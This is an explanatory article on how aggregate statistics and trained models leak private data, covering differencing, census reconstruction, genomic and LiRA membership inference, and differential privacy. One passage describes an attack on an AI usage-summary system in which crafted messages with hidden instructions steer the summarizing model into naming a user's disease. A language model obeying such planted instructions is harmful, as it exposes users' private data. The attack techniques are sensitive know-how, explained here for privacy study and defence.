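# How aggregate statistics and model outputs reveal sensitive facts about training data, users and deployments

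## How can a total or an average reveal something it does not state?

An aggregate statistic is a number or short text that summarizes many records, such as a count, an average, a test score, or a description of a thousand conversations. Governments, employers, hospitals and AI companies publish aggregate statistics so that outsiders can learn about a group without seeing anyone's record. But an exact total depends on every record in it, so a reader who knows a little more than the publisher expected can sometimes work out what a single record contains. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, at first for census files and databases of patients or employees. It now also arises with AI models trained on private text and with company reports on how people use chatbots.

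Suppose a firm with 20 staff publishes its average salary every month. In March the average is 50,000. One person leaves, and in April the average of the remaining 19 is 49,000. The March payroll was 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 and the April payroll was 19 × 49,000 = 931,000, so the person who left earned 69,000. Subtracting one published aggregate from another to isolate the records in which they differ is called differencing.

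The subtraction works only if nobody else's pay changed, and it exposes a particular person only to a reader who knows who left. This knowledge is called side information, which means whatever an outsider already knows about a person, dataset or organisation before seeing the release. An attacker is anyone who uncovers the withheld fact, even without breaking into a system. In this example, the attacker could be a colleague.

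Rounding helps somewhat. If the firm rounds its averages to the nearest 100, each may be off by up to 50, so the leaver's salary must lie between 67,050 and 70,950, which is still a fairly narrow range. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 widens the range to between 49,500 and 88,500.

### Why a minimum group size does not stop it

Many publishers set a minimum group size and release nothing about groups with fewer people or records. A minimum of ten would still have let the firm above publish its averages, which covered groups of 20 and 19. The rule applies to each group separately, but the leak comes from the difference between the two. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) makes the general point for a database that answers counting questions. Even if two counts both meet the minimum, subtracting one from the other gives the count for the small group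 included in the larger count but not the smaller.

The classic treatment is *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979), which uses the example of an invented college with 12 employees. One of them, Dodd, is the only female professor of computer science. The college's database answers only questions that cover between two and ten people. It needs the upper limit because subtracting the total for everybody except Dodd from the total for everybody would also give her salary. An attacker asks for the total salary of the women, which is $90,000, and then for the total salary of the women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The database answers both questions because the groups have five and four members, and the difference between the two totals is Dodd's salary, $15,000.

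That attack needs a fresh pair of questions for each victim. Denning and colleagues went on to describe a "general tracker", which does not. In a database of *n* records with a minimum group size of *k*, the attacker picks any characteristic *T* that at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* people share. "Male" will do in the college, with seven people. For any group *C* that is too small to ask about directly,

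total(*C*) = total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(everybody).

Adding the permitted answers for men and women gives a total of $194,000 for everybody. With Dodd as *C*, the other two answers are $119,000 and $90,000. Their sum counts Dodd twice and every other employee once, so subtracting $194,000 leaves Dodd's $15,000 again.

Raising *k* does not make the rule secure. General trackers can exist until *k* reaches a quarter of the database, and a variant with two characteristics works up to a third. Beyond that point, attacks tailored to one person usually remain possible, although the database answers too few questions to be of much statistical use. Attackers also don't need to know much. In one medical database that Denning and colleagues cite, ten characteristics were enough to single out 98 percent of the records.

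All this assumes that the attacker chooses the questions. A statistical office that publishes a fixed set of tables gives an attacker fewer figures to subtract from one another, but the tables can still reveal facts about individuals. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) tried to infer an undisclosed attribute of individual people from a limited set of fixed statistics drawn from US census data. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, their attack had a true positive rate of 14 percent. Larger sets of accurate tables can allow an attacker to rebuild the underlying records wholesale.

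An attacker who can add records can also get around the minimum group size. Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, sorts conversations with the company's Claude assistant into groups of similar ones, discards groups below a minimum size such as 50, and has a language model summarise the rest. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and fed it 49 copies of a message written to resemble one target's medical conversation. The copies alone fall short of the minimum, but if the target's conversation is grouped with them, the group reaches 50 and the system releases a summary. Instructions hidden in the copies steer the language model towards naming the target's disease in that summary.

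### Kinds of secret, and the channels through which they leak

Dodd's salary is a secret about one person, but a secret can also be about a whole dataset. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that trains a chatbot on conversations between its doctors and patients. The hospital does not want outsiders to know what fraction of those patients have HIV, a figure that no single conversation contains.

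Organisations also have secrets about what they are building, whom they serve and how they use AI. Suppose a company that rents out an AI model reports 40 million requests in one month and 28 million in the next, after a well-known customer left. A competitor can subtract, as in the salary case, to estimate that the customer made roughly 12 million requests a month, though with more error because other customers' use will have changed too. Sometimes a single record contains an organisation's secret. Annamalai and colleagues also planted API keys, the passwords software uses to access an online service, in 100 invented coding requests, and recovered 56 of them from the summaries.

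One way these facts get out is through the behaviour of a trained model. Huang and colleagues prompted models trained on medical conversations with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and let them continue. They then used the share of generated patients who were female to estimate the share of women in the training data.

Published evaluation scores can also reveal the hidden test answers, because the scores depend on those answers. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) describes doing this in a cancer-screening contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions that reports a score for each entry. Whitehill worked through the test cases in small batches, used the scores to deduce the hidden answers, and reached fourth place out of 848 without training a model to do the task.

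The remaining channel is usage statistics, which AI companies report to describe how people use their products. Clio's summaries are one example. Another is a Google report on image generation, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). It sorts 2.1 million conversations with the Gemini assistant into about 800 clusters and gives the percentage of conversations in each cluster in which users asked for things like removing an object or changing the lighting. Without protection, figures this detailed could expose a user whose request was unusual.

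### Which inferences count as leaks

Outsiders can learn something about a person from a statistic even when no data has leaked. Dwork (2011) gives a hypothetical example in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises the premiums of Mary, a smoker. The finding has harmed her, though it may also prompt her to quit. But her premiums would have gone up whether or not she had taken part in the study, so her participation did her no harm. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) makes the same point using the first statistics linking cigarettes to deaths from lung cancer, which appeared in 1954. People can use them to infer something about the risk of a smoker born in the 1980s, whose record the statistics cannot have leaked.

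So a published statistic leaks a fact about a person only if the attacker would not have learned it with that person's record left out. The departing employee's salary was a leak, because without that employee in the March figures both averages would be 49,000 and there would be nothing to subtract. Mary's insurer would have learned the same thing if the study had left her out, so what it learned was not a leak.

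One side of a public dispute in 2021 relied on this distinction, when the US Census Bureau was preparing a new privacy protection system for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues tested the system by predicting the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with the newly protected data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the system might not protect privacy universally. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that Kenny and colleagues had mistaken scientific inference for a privacy leak. The predictions rely on a relationship between name, place and ethnicity across the population. If a voter moves across the country, the prediction may change even though that voter's census record has not.

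*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010), however, describes the same kind of prediction as an attack, because it can infer private facts about people with non-trivial accuracy whether they contributed their data, withheld it or lied. If an insurer correctly guesses someone's illness, it may not matter much to that person which record the guess came from. But a broad definition can also rule out useful research. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) finds that, on a strict reading of Opinion 05/2014, European guidance on what counts as anonymous data, the smoking study itself would fail, because Alice knows that Bob smokes and so learns something new about him from the study. The same reading would forbid practically every useful release. That seems a good reason to keep the narrower test for leaks and leave the harm done by true general findings to other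 rules, such as those on what insurers may take into account.

There is no such test for secrets about datasets and organisations. Removing one patient from a training set of 15,000 changes the share with any given disease by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the attacker still learns the hospital's secret. Here the owner wanted to hide the general pattern, which was harmless to disclose in Mary's case. Huang and colleagues therefore define the risk as revealing a property of the data that the owner does not intend to disclose. They concede that hiding a property may be unrealistic when it is closely related to what the model has to learn. Often it is not, and a customer-service model, for example, can do its job without revealing the profile of the firm's typical customer.

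### Differential privacy and the meaning of ε

Differential privacy turns the question of leaving one record out into a mathematical guarantee. The publisher passes the data through a procedure *K* that involves some randomness, usually random noise added to the results. In the definition that Dwork gives, *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by at most one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

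Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Because *D* and *D′* are interchangeable, the same factor also limits how much less likely a result can become. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives a stronger guarantee.

The firm's exact averages fail this definition at every value of ε. An average of 50,000 has probability one when the leaver's record is in the data and probability zero when it is not, and no multiple of zero is as large as one. Any publisher who wants the guarantee has to add some randomness, which makes the results somewhat less accurate.

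A convenient way to read ε is in odds. Imagine an attacker who already knows every other record and wants to know whether one particular record is in the data. Seeing the release can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε:

| ε | Most the odds can grow | Starting from even odds | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | about 3 in a million |
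| 25 | about 70 billion times | near certainty | over 99.99% |

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents the same limit as a bound on how well anyone can test one hypothesis against another. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of the people absent from the data can correctly flag at most 2.7 percent of those present. At ε = 25, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

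These are upper limits, and actual attacks may fall well short of them. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania, a Google system that produces summaries like Clio's with a slightly looser form of the guarantee. Every disease the attack extracted from Clio was correct, compared with 15 to 51 percent of those it extracted from Urania at ε = 25, depending on the language models used. Accuracy was lower on Urania because the noise made some summaries name diseases at random. At ε = 50, it rose to between 58 and 100 percent. Annamalai and colleagues regard both settings as probably inadequate in the worst case, and resistance to one attack is little evidence of resistance to another. Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who also used Urania, kept the total ε for all their statistics to 0.04 or less.

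The phrase "differentially private" therefore means little until the publisher gives ε and says what counts as one record. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but a person may have had many. Each additional conversation multiplies the possible change in the odds again, so for someone with 30 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 1.2, and the odds can grow by a factor of 3.3 instead of 1.04. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, issued guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, which mention vendors who might promise that their software makes re-identification impossible.

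Differential privacy also does not hide the hospital's HIV rate. It limits what a release can reveal about any one record, but readers can still see population patterns as accurately as the noise allows, which makes the method useful to a census bureau.

Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime of studies and databases. If a publisher makes two releases from the same records at ε = 1 each, the guarantee for the pair is ε = 2, and the odds can grow by a factor of 7.4. After ten such releases, the factor can reach about 22,000.

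## Why can many accurate totals be turned back into individual records?

Every exact statistic is an equation whose unknowns are the individual records. One equation usually has many solutions, but each further statistic rules some of them out, and a large enough set may leave only one. A reconstruction attack solves these equations to recover individual records from published aggregates. The simplest version is differencing, which uses two equations that differ in a single unknown.

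Suppose a statistical office publishes three figures about a street where two women and a man live. The mean age of the three residents is 40, their median age is 36, and the mean age of the women is 33. The three ages add up to 3 × 40 = 120 and the women's ages to 2 × 33 = 66, so the man is 54. The women's ages could still be any of 34 whole-number pairs, from 0 and 66 to 33 and 33. But the median is 36 and the man is older than that, so one woman must be 36 and the other 30. Each figure covers at least two people, and any two of the figures alone would leave several possibilities.

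Rounding or random noise turns each equation into a range, so more sets of records fit the published totals. The amount of error a publisher needs to add depends on how many statistics it releases.

### How much error prevents reconstruction

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, answered this question for a simple database of *n* people, each with one secret yes-or-no value, such as whether they have a certain disease. An attacker can choose any subset of the people and ask how many have a "yes", and each answer is off by at most *E*. Dinur and Nissim proved that if *E* is well below √*n*, the attacker can recover nearly all the values from the answers for about *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen subsets, with a practical amount of computing.

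An attacker may be able to ask how many people in any subset are a "yes", and get answers that are each within *E* of the true count. The attacker then searches for any list of values whose counts are also within *E* of all the answers. The search will succeed because the true list meets this condition. In the subset of people wrongly marked "yes" on the attacker's list, the true count is zero and the list's count is the size of the subset. Both counts are within *E* of the same answer, so the subset has at most 2*E* people. The same limit applies to people wrongly marked "no", so the list contains at most 4*E* mistakes. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, at least 96 percent of the list is right.

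But 10,000 people have 2^10,000 subsets, far too many to ask about. Random subsets get round this if the errors are smaller. Take the same 10,000 people and an error of at most 5:

1. For each question, the attacker tosses a coin for every person and asks about those who get heads.
2. Consider a list with mistakes about 1,000 people. Roughly half of them land in any random subset. Some mistakes push the list's count up and others push it down, so they may largely cancel, but chance still typically leaves a gap of around √1,000 ÷ 2, or 16, between the list's count and the true one.
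3. If the gap is more than 10, the list's count is more than 5 away from the database's answer, and the attacker can reject the list. This happens for at least about half of all random subsets.
4. The list therefore has a chance of about one in 2^20,000 of surviving 20,000 questions. Lists with more mistakes do no better. Since there are only 2^10,000 lists in total, it is almost certain that no list with 1,000 or more mistakes survives.
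5. Any list that does survive is at least 90 percent right. Trying every list would take too long, so the attacker uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints at once. It allows each value to be a fraction between 0 and 1, and the attacker rounds the results. Dinur and Nissim proved that this shortcut also recovers nearly everything, though it needs somewhat more questions.

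The threshold of √*n* comes from the second step. Even a list that is wrong about everybody may give a total for a random subset that differs from the true total by only about √*n* ÷ 2, so errors much larger than that can hide the difference. Dinur and Nissim also showed that noise somewhat above √*n* can be enough to protect the records if the attacker knows nothing about the values beforehand and can ask only a limited number of questions.

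For a million people, √*n* is 1,000. An error of that size would hardly matter in a national total, but it would make a count for a village of 300 useless. The theorem is therefore a problem for publishers who want to release accurate figures for many small groups.

### An attack on a commercial system

Real systems try to stop users from naming arbitrary subsets. Aircloak sold one such system, Diffix, as a way to analyse sensitive data in compliance with European privacy law. Diffix answered unlimited counting questions, but it suppressed small counts and added more noise to questions with more conditions. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks in a test environment. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) describes one such attack.

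Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to find out which loans had the status "C". Listing the members of a random subset would have taken many conditions, and the noise would have been too large for the answer to be useful. Instead, they selected clients by a calculation on their identification numbers. A typical query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and counted the client if a chosen decimal digit was even. The digits are erratic enough to pass for random, and the query stays short. By varying the prime, the power, the digit and the divisor, they produced 3,500 queries, which Diffix answered with noise that had a standard deviation of 4.

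A linear program then looked for the values that disagreed least, in total, with the answers. It got every loan right for ranges of identification numbers that contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 clients. The square roots of these client counts run from about 9 to 12, so the noise was below the level at which the theorem stops giving the attacker an advantage.

In simulations with 100 people and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99 percent once the standard deviation of the noise reached 5, and below 95 percent at 7. Asking more questions made up for more noise. At a standard deviation of 4, accuracy passed 95 percent after 1,150 questions and 99 percent after 2,050. A laptop solved each linear program in less than four seconds. An attacker may not need to know the identification numbers in advance. In a simulated attack on a range of 100 possible numbers, the method found 11 of the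 12 in use, with no false positives.

Aircloak reported that it had fixed the weakness. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that does not let users specify which people go into a count. Reconstruction is still possible if the table has a text column of randomly assigned characters, such as long account codes, and the attacker knows everyone's code. The attacker can then group people by fragments of their codes instead of by coin tosses.

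### The 2010 US census

Outsiders cannot choose the subsets in fixed tables. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, identifies only one successful linear reconstruction from real statistics of this kind, by the US Census Bureau on its own 2010 census.

The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, and some blocks have only one resident. To protect unusual households, the Bureau had first swapped some households' records with others from elsewhere. It considered the swapped records confidential but assumed tables made from them were safe to publish. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the records from 34 sets of tables.

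In some blocks, individual records can be worked out by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables together show that he was a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), who are critics of the Census Bureau, work through a New York block with 474 residents, including 50 women aged 22 to 24. The tables show that 44 of these women are White and 43 are White and non-Hispanic, so one is White and Hispanic. They also show two Hispanic women in this age group, so one more remains to be identified. She is not one of the five Asian women, because the block has no Hispanic Asian residents. She must be the only woman left, whose race the census recorded as "other".

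Abowd and colleagues gave the equations for the whole country to a solver. The unknowns were how many residents of each block had each combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity, and every cell in the tables supplied an equation. They then calculated how far two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. Without two of the 34 sets of tables, blocks with only one solution would have been home to 83 million people. These results use age bands, which are single years up to 21 and mostly five years wide after that. An outsider could repeat both calculations with public data to find out which blocks have only one solution.

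Abowd and colleagues then compared the rebuilt records with the census answers from before the swapping. They found that 91.9 percent matched with age bands, but only 46.6 percent with exact ages.

The rebuilt records have no names, so an attacker has to re-identify people by matching the records to names from another source. One Alabama block with 16 residents, 12 Black and four White, had a single man aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knows his address and age can find his record and learn that he gave his race as White. To test re-identification nationally, Abowd and colleagues linked the rebuilt records to lists of named people by block, sex and age, and checked whether the race and ethnicity in each record were right for the person named. They were right for 208.5 million people, or 75.5 percent of those on the list, when the researchers used an ideal list taken from the census itself. They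 were right for 68.5 million, or 24 percent, when the researchers used marketing data that the Bureau had bought around 2010.

### Was the attack better than guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks, drew ages and sexes at random, and found that 52.6 percent of the draws matched somebody on the block. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying these two rates gives an expected match rate of 40.9 percent without using the detailed tables, not far below the 46.5 percent the Bureau then reported for exact ages.

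Abowd and colleagues reply that this calculation allows one resident to match any number of guesses, whereas their procedure uses each resident only once. The comparison is also about exact ages, the weakest part of the reconstruction. The tables give the number of men and women in each age band on each block, so sex and age band don't have to be guessed. Ruggles and Van Riper accept that anyone can rearrange the main table into individual records that are nearly perfect apart from the exact ages.

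Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. Many solutions do exist for exact ages, but with age bands, the calculation for the 97 million people rules out any alternative. By 2024, Muralidhar and Ruggles were going further than the Bureau, and estimated that simple arithmetic recovers the sex, age group, race and ethnicity of over 90 percent of the population. They count this against the Bureau, arguing that if the records were so easy to look up, its staff can hardly have missed it in 2010, and presumably published the tables because they thought the risk of re-identification was very small.

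The critics have a much stronger case against the re-identification figures. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4 percent of people can be told apart by sex and age group. On a block with ten White, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24, the attack would assign ten names to ten identical records at random and count ten successes, although the attacker would learn nothing beyond what the make-up of the block already suggests. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, predicted that everyone belonged to the majority race of their block, and called this a "non-attack" because census data is supposed to allow such inferences. Such a guess is not a leak, because it would be the same without the person's own record.

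Abowd and colleagues also made the comparison with guessing, using two methods. One always chose the most common race and ethnicity on the block, and the other guessed each combination in proportion to how common it was. The table shows the percentage of guesses that were right.

| People and source of names | Reconstruction | Most common | In proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ideal list | 77.9 | 76.6 | 66.3 |
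| Everyone, marketing data | 41.2 | 45.9 | 39.9 |
| Most exposed people, ideal list | 95.2 | 2.5 | 20.2 |
| Most exposed people, marketing data | 95.4 | 3.3 | 20.9 |

For the population as a whole, guessing the majority did about as well as the attack, and with marketing data, guessing did better. The totals of 208.5 million and 68.5 million are therefore a poor measure of how much the tables leaked.

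The most exposed people are the roughly 3.4 million who live in a block with only one solution, are the only person there of their sex and age band, and differ from the block's majority in race or ethnicity. With the ideal list, the attack made a guess for 2.4 million of them and was right about 95 percent of the time. For the other 0.9 million, swapping had removed the matching record from the block. The objection about identical records does not apply to this group, because nobody else on the block shares their sex and age band. The correct guesses also reveal something an attacker could not have learned without these people's data, because the tables would then show no such person on the block.

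It is less clear how much an outsider could do with the reconstructed records. The 95.4 percent figure for marketing data covers only people whom the data placed on the right block. Just 37 percent of the marketing entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band, and an outsider would not know which ones. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

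The two sides also disagree about how much harm a leak would do. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that the census asks for little very sensitive information, and that voter and property records often contain the same facts. Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only an example, and that a similar attack might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more residents than a lease allows. This would require reconstructing family relationships, which the 2010 tables do not break down by sex, age and race in the same way. Muralidhar and Ruggles expect that many solutions would fit the tables. As they note, the Bureau has never published a reconstruction that includes family relationships, so the more alarming examples are still speculation.

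The U.S. Census Bureau added random noise to its 2020 tables to stop attacks that reconstruct individual records from totals. The Commerce Department has since prohibited this method, according to a notice on the Bureau's page *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*.

### Releases too small for full reconstruction

The 2010 attack used about 5 billion statistics, or 16 for every resident. Most publishers release far fewer, so many different sets of records fit their figures. A reconstruction attack picks one of these sets, which may be wrong about any given person. But an attacker may need to know only what those sets have in common, or which value is more likely for one target.

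DeSIA, an attack by Mao and colleagues, uses this idea. As the secret data, they used individual-level records that the Census Bureau had released in 2020 with its new protections. From each of ten large blocks they set aside a tenth of the residents, a little over 450 people, as the dataset to attack. They published about one exact count for every four people in it, drawn at random from the kinds of tables the Bureau uses. The attacker had to determine whether a target was Hispanic. Mao and colleagues replaced everyone's true answer with a coin toss, so that the attacker could not infer the answer from the target's race or neighbourhood and could learn it only from the published counts.

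DeSIA first uses a solver to find a set of records that fits the counts. The solver then searches for another set that also fits but gives the target the opposite value. If there is none, the attacker knows the target's value for certain, even though the rest of the dataset may still be ambiguous.

If both values are possible, DeSIA uses statistics to infer which one the target has. The attacker builds 20,000 simulated datasets that include the target, assigns the target a known, randomly chosen value in each, and computes the same counts for every dataset. The attacker then trains a simple machine-learning model on how the counts tend to differ between the two values and applies it to the real counts.

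Mao and colleagues measured overall success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeSIA scored 0.75. The Census Bureau's method, which they adapted by taking a majority vote over 100 reconstructions, scored 0.63, and the best competing method scored 0.64. The gap was wider for the most exposed people. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, DeSIA found 14 percent of the Hispanic targets, while the reconstruction attacks found hardly any. After they removed the targets whose value could be determined by arithmetic alone, DeSIA still scored 0.67 and found 6 percent.

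The attacker in these tests knows the target's sex, exact age and race, knows that nobody else in the dataset shares all three, and can use records of the other nine-tenths of the block to build the simulations. A stranger would know less, though an employer or a government agency might know almost as much. The results also depend on which statistics are published. All the attacks did worse on a second census dataset, where the published counts covered only one or two characteristics at a time and so revealed less about any one person.

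Adding noise weakened DeSIA only gradually. It still beat guessing at noise levels that reduced the Bureau's method to chance, because its model can use a tendency in the counts even when the equations in the Bureau's solver no longer hold. With small changes, DeSIA can also infer whether a person's record is in the dataset. On that task it scored 0.85, and at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 it correctly identified 10 percent of the people who were in the data.

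## Can outsiders tell whether one person's data went into a statistic or a model?

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was among the data behind a statistic or a model. Learning that someone's record is in a dataset may be enough to reveal something sensitive about them. If the dataset covers patients in a schizophrenia study, everyone in it presumably has schizophrenia. DeSIA could infer membership for some people from a small set of census counts.

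Genetic studies of disease publish far more figures. They compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, which are positions where human DNA commonly differs by a single letter. A SNP usually has two variants, and people have two copies of most positions, so the frequency of one variant in a single person is 0, 0.5 or 1. In the 2000s, many studies released the average frequency of each variant among their participants, partly to avoid sharing anyone's genetic data.

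Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that these averages can reveal who took part. Their main aim was to help forensic scientists tell whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture left by many people, but the same test works on a study's published averages. It requires the person's own genetic data and the average frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each SNP, let *Y* be the frequency in the person, *M* the frequency in the study and *Pop* the frequency in the reference population. The test calculates

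*D* = |*Y* − *Pop*| − |*Y* − *M*|,

which is positive if the person is closer to the study than to the population. It then combines the results for all *s* SNPs:

*T* = (average of *D*) ÷ (standard deviation of *D* ÷ √*s*).

In theory, *T* is usually between −2 and 2 for someone outside the study. A much larger value suggests that the person took part.

### Why thousands of tiny shifts add up

In a study of 100 people, a participant with two copies of a variant whose population frequency is 0.5 raises its expected frequency in the study from 0.5 to 0.505. This shift is too small to notice at a single SNP, because chance differences among the other participants typically move the frequency by about 0.035. But chance moves it up at some SNPs and down at others, while the participant always moves it towards their own genotype. Averaged over 10,000 independent SNPs of this kind, the chance part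 shrinks to about 0.035 ÷ √10,000 = 0.00035, while the participant's part stays at 0.005, which is 14 times as large.

Each person has less influence on the averages in a larger study, so an attacker needs more SNPs. Visscher and Hill (2009) proved in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* that the test's power depends on the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of participants. An attacker needs about six SNPs per participant to find 80 percent of participants while wrongly flagging 5 percent of outsiders, and about 50 to find 99 percent while wrongly flagging one outsider in a million. People inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so the human genome has only about 50,000 independent ones. The test can therefore meet the stricter standard in studies of up to about 1,000 people, and the looser one in studies of up to about 8,000. Both limits assume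 that the attacker knows the population's frequencies very accurately. If the reference sample is only as large as the study, the attacker needs twice as many SNPs.

Homer and colleagues tried their test on laboratory mixtures that each contained DNA from 41 to 231 people. It identified every contributor they looked for, including some who had supplied well under 1 percent of the DNA, and never misidentified anyone else as a contributor. But the people outside each mixture also served as its reference population, so the researchers never tried the test on anyone who was in neither group.

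Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tried the test on outsiders. They split most of the women in a breast cancer study into two groups of just over 1,000, one with the disease and one without, and left 200 others out of both. The threshold was meant to flag 5 percent of outsiders, but the test wrongly placed 69 percent of the 200 in one of the groups. One reason was that neighbouring SNPs are correlated, so *T* varies more than the formula assumes. Small differences in ancestry also add up across SNPs, just as the effects of membership do, and the test flagged all 90 Yoruba people they tried it on.

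With only 50,000 SNPs, the false alarm rate among the 200 women fell to 21 percent, and the test still found 96 percent of the members. Even with all the SNPs, members and outsiders had clearly different scores, so the averages did reveal who took part. The hard part was knowing where to set the threshold. Visscher and Hill devised a better-calibrated test. In simulations of a study of 1,000 people, it found all the participants and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of outsiders.

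### How the release rules changed

In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, closed public access even to average frequencies from studies they had paid for (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009, *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*). Researchers then had to apply to NIH for its figures.

Ten years later, NIH reversed the decision for most studies. Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that journals and public databases had kept publishing such averages. NIH knew of no one who had used them to match a person to a study, except in research meant to show that it was possible. This is only partly reassuring, since someone who did it secretly would have no reason to report it.

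The new rule took effect on May 1, 2019. NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) stress that an attacker must already have the person's genetic data. Institutions can still have NIH restrict summary results from sensitive studies, such as those of small isolated populations or stigmatised conditions. NIH (2025) has since proposed stricter rules for individual genetic data, but suggested that summary results typically need no such controls.

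### From averages to trained models

Like an average, a trained model depends on the records that went into it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step is meant to lower the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on some of the training records. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If a model assigns a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 50 percent, its loss is 0.69, and at 90 percent it is 0.11. For a language model, the loss on a text is the average over its tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

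A model tends to have a lower loss on records it trained on, so the simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold. But loss also depends on how predictable the record is. A standard form letter will have a low loss even if it was never in the training data, while a letter full of unusual names may have a high loss even if it was. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the attack. To set these thresholds, the attacker must estimate what each record's loss would have been if the model hadn't trained on it. Homer and colleagues used a reference population for the same purpose.

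In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri and colleagues proposed a way to learn how a model's outputs on its training records differ from its outputs on other records. The attacker trains several shadow models, which imitate the target model, on data the attacker has chosen. The attacker then gives each shadow model some records from its training data and some it was not trained on, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker trains another model to tell these two groups of outputs apart, then applies it to the target's outputs. For many models, simply flagging records on which the target is very confident is nearly as accurate, according to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019).

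The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, makes better use of shadow models by studying each record separately. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it. The steps, with invented numbers, are:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, some with the target record and some without it.
2. Each shadow model gives the record's correct answer some probability *p*. The attacker converts this to a score, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because such scores roughly follow a bell curve.
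3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it. Suppose the averages are 5 and 3, and both standard deviations are 1.
4. The attacker gives the record to the target model, which scores 5.2. On these curves, that score is about 11 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.
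5. The attacker flags the record if this ratio is above a threshold, chosen to keep false alarms rare.

Anyone testing a new record has to train new shadow models that include it. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's score for the record is unusually high compared with theirs. LiRA works best on models that have learned the particulars of their training data as well as the general patterns. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's success is closely related to how much higher a model's loss is on new records than on training records.

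### Which measure of success matters for privacy

The true-positive rate of an attack is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

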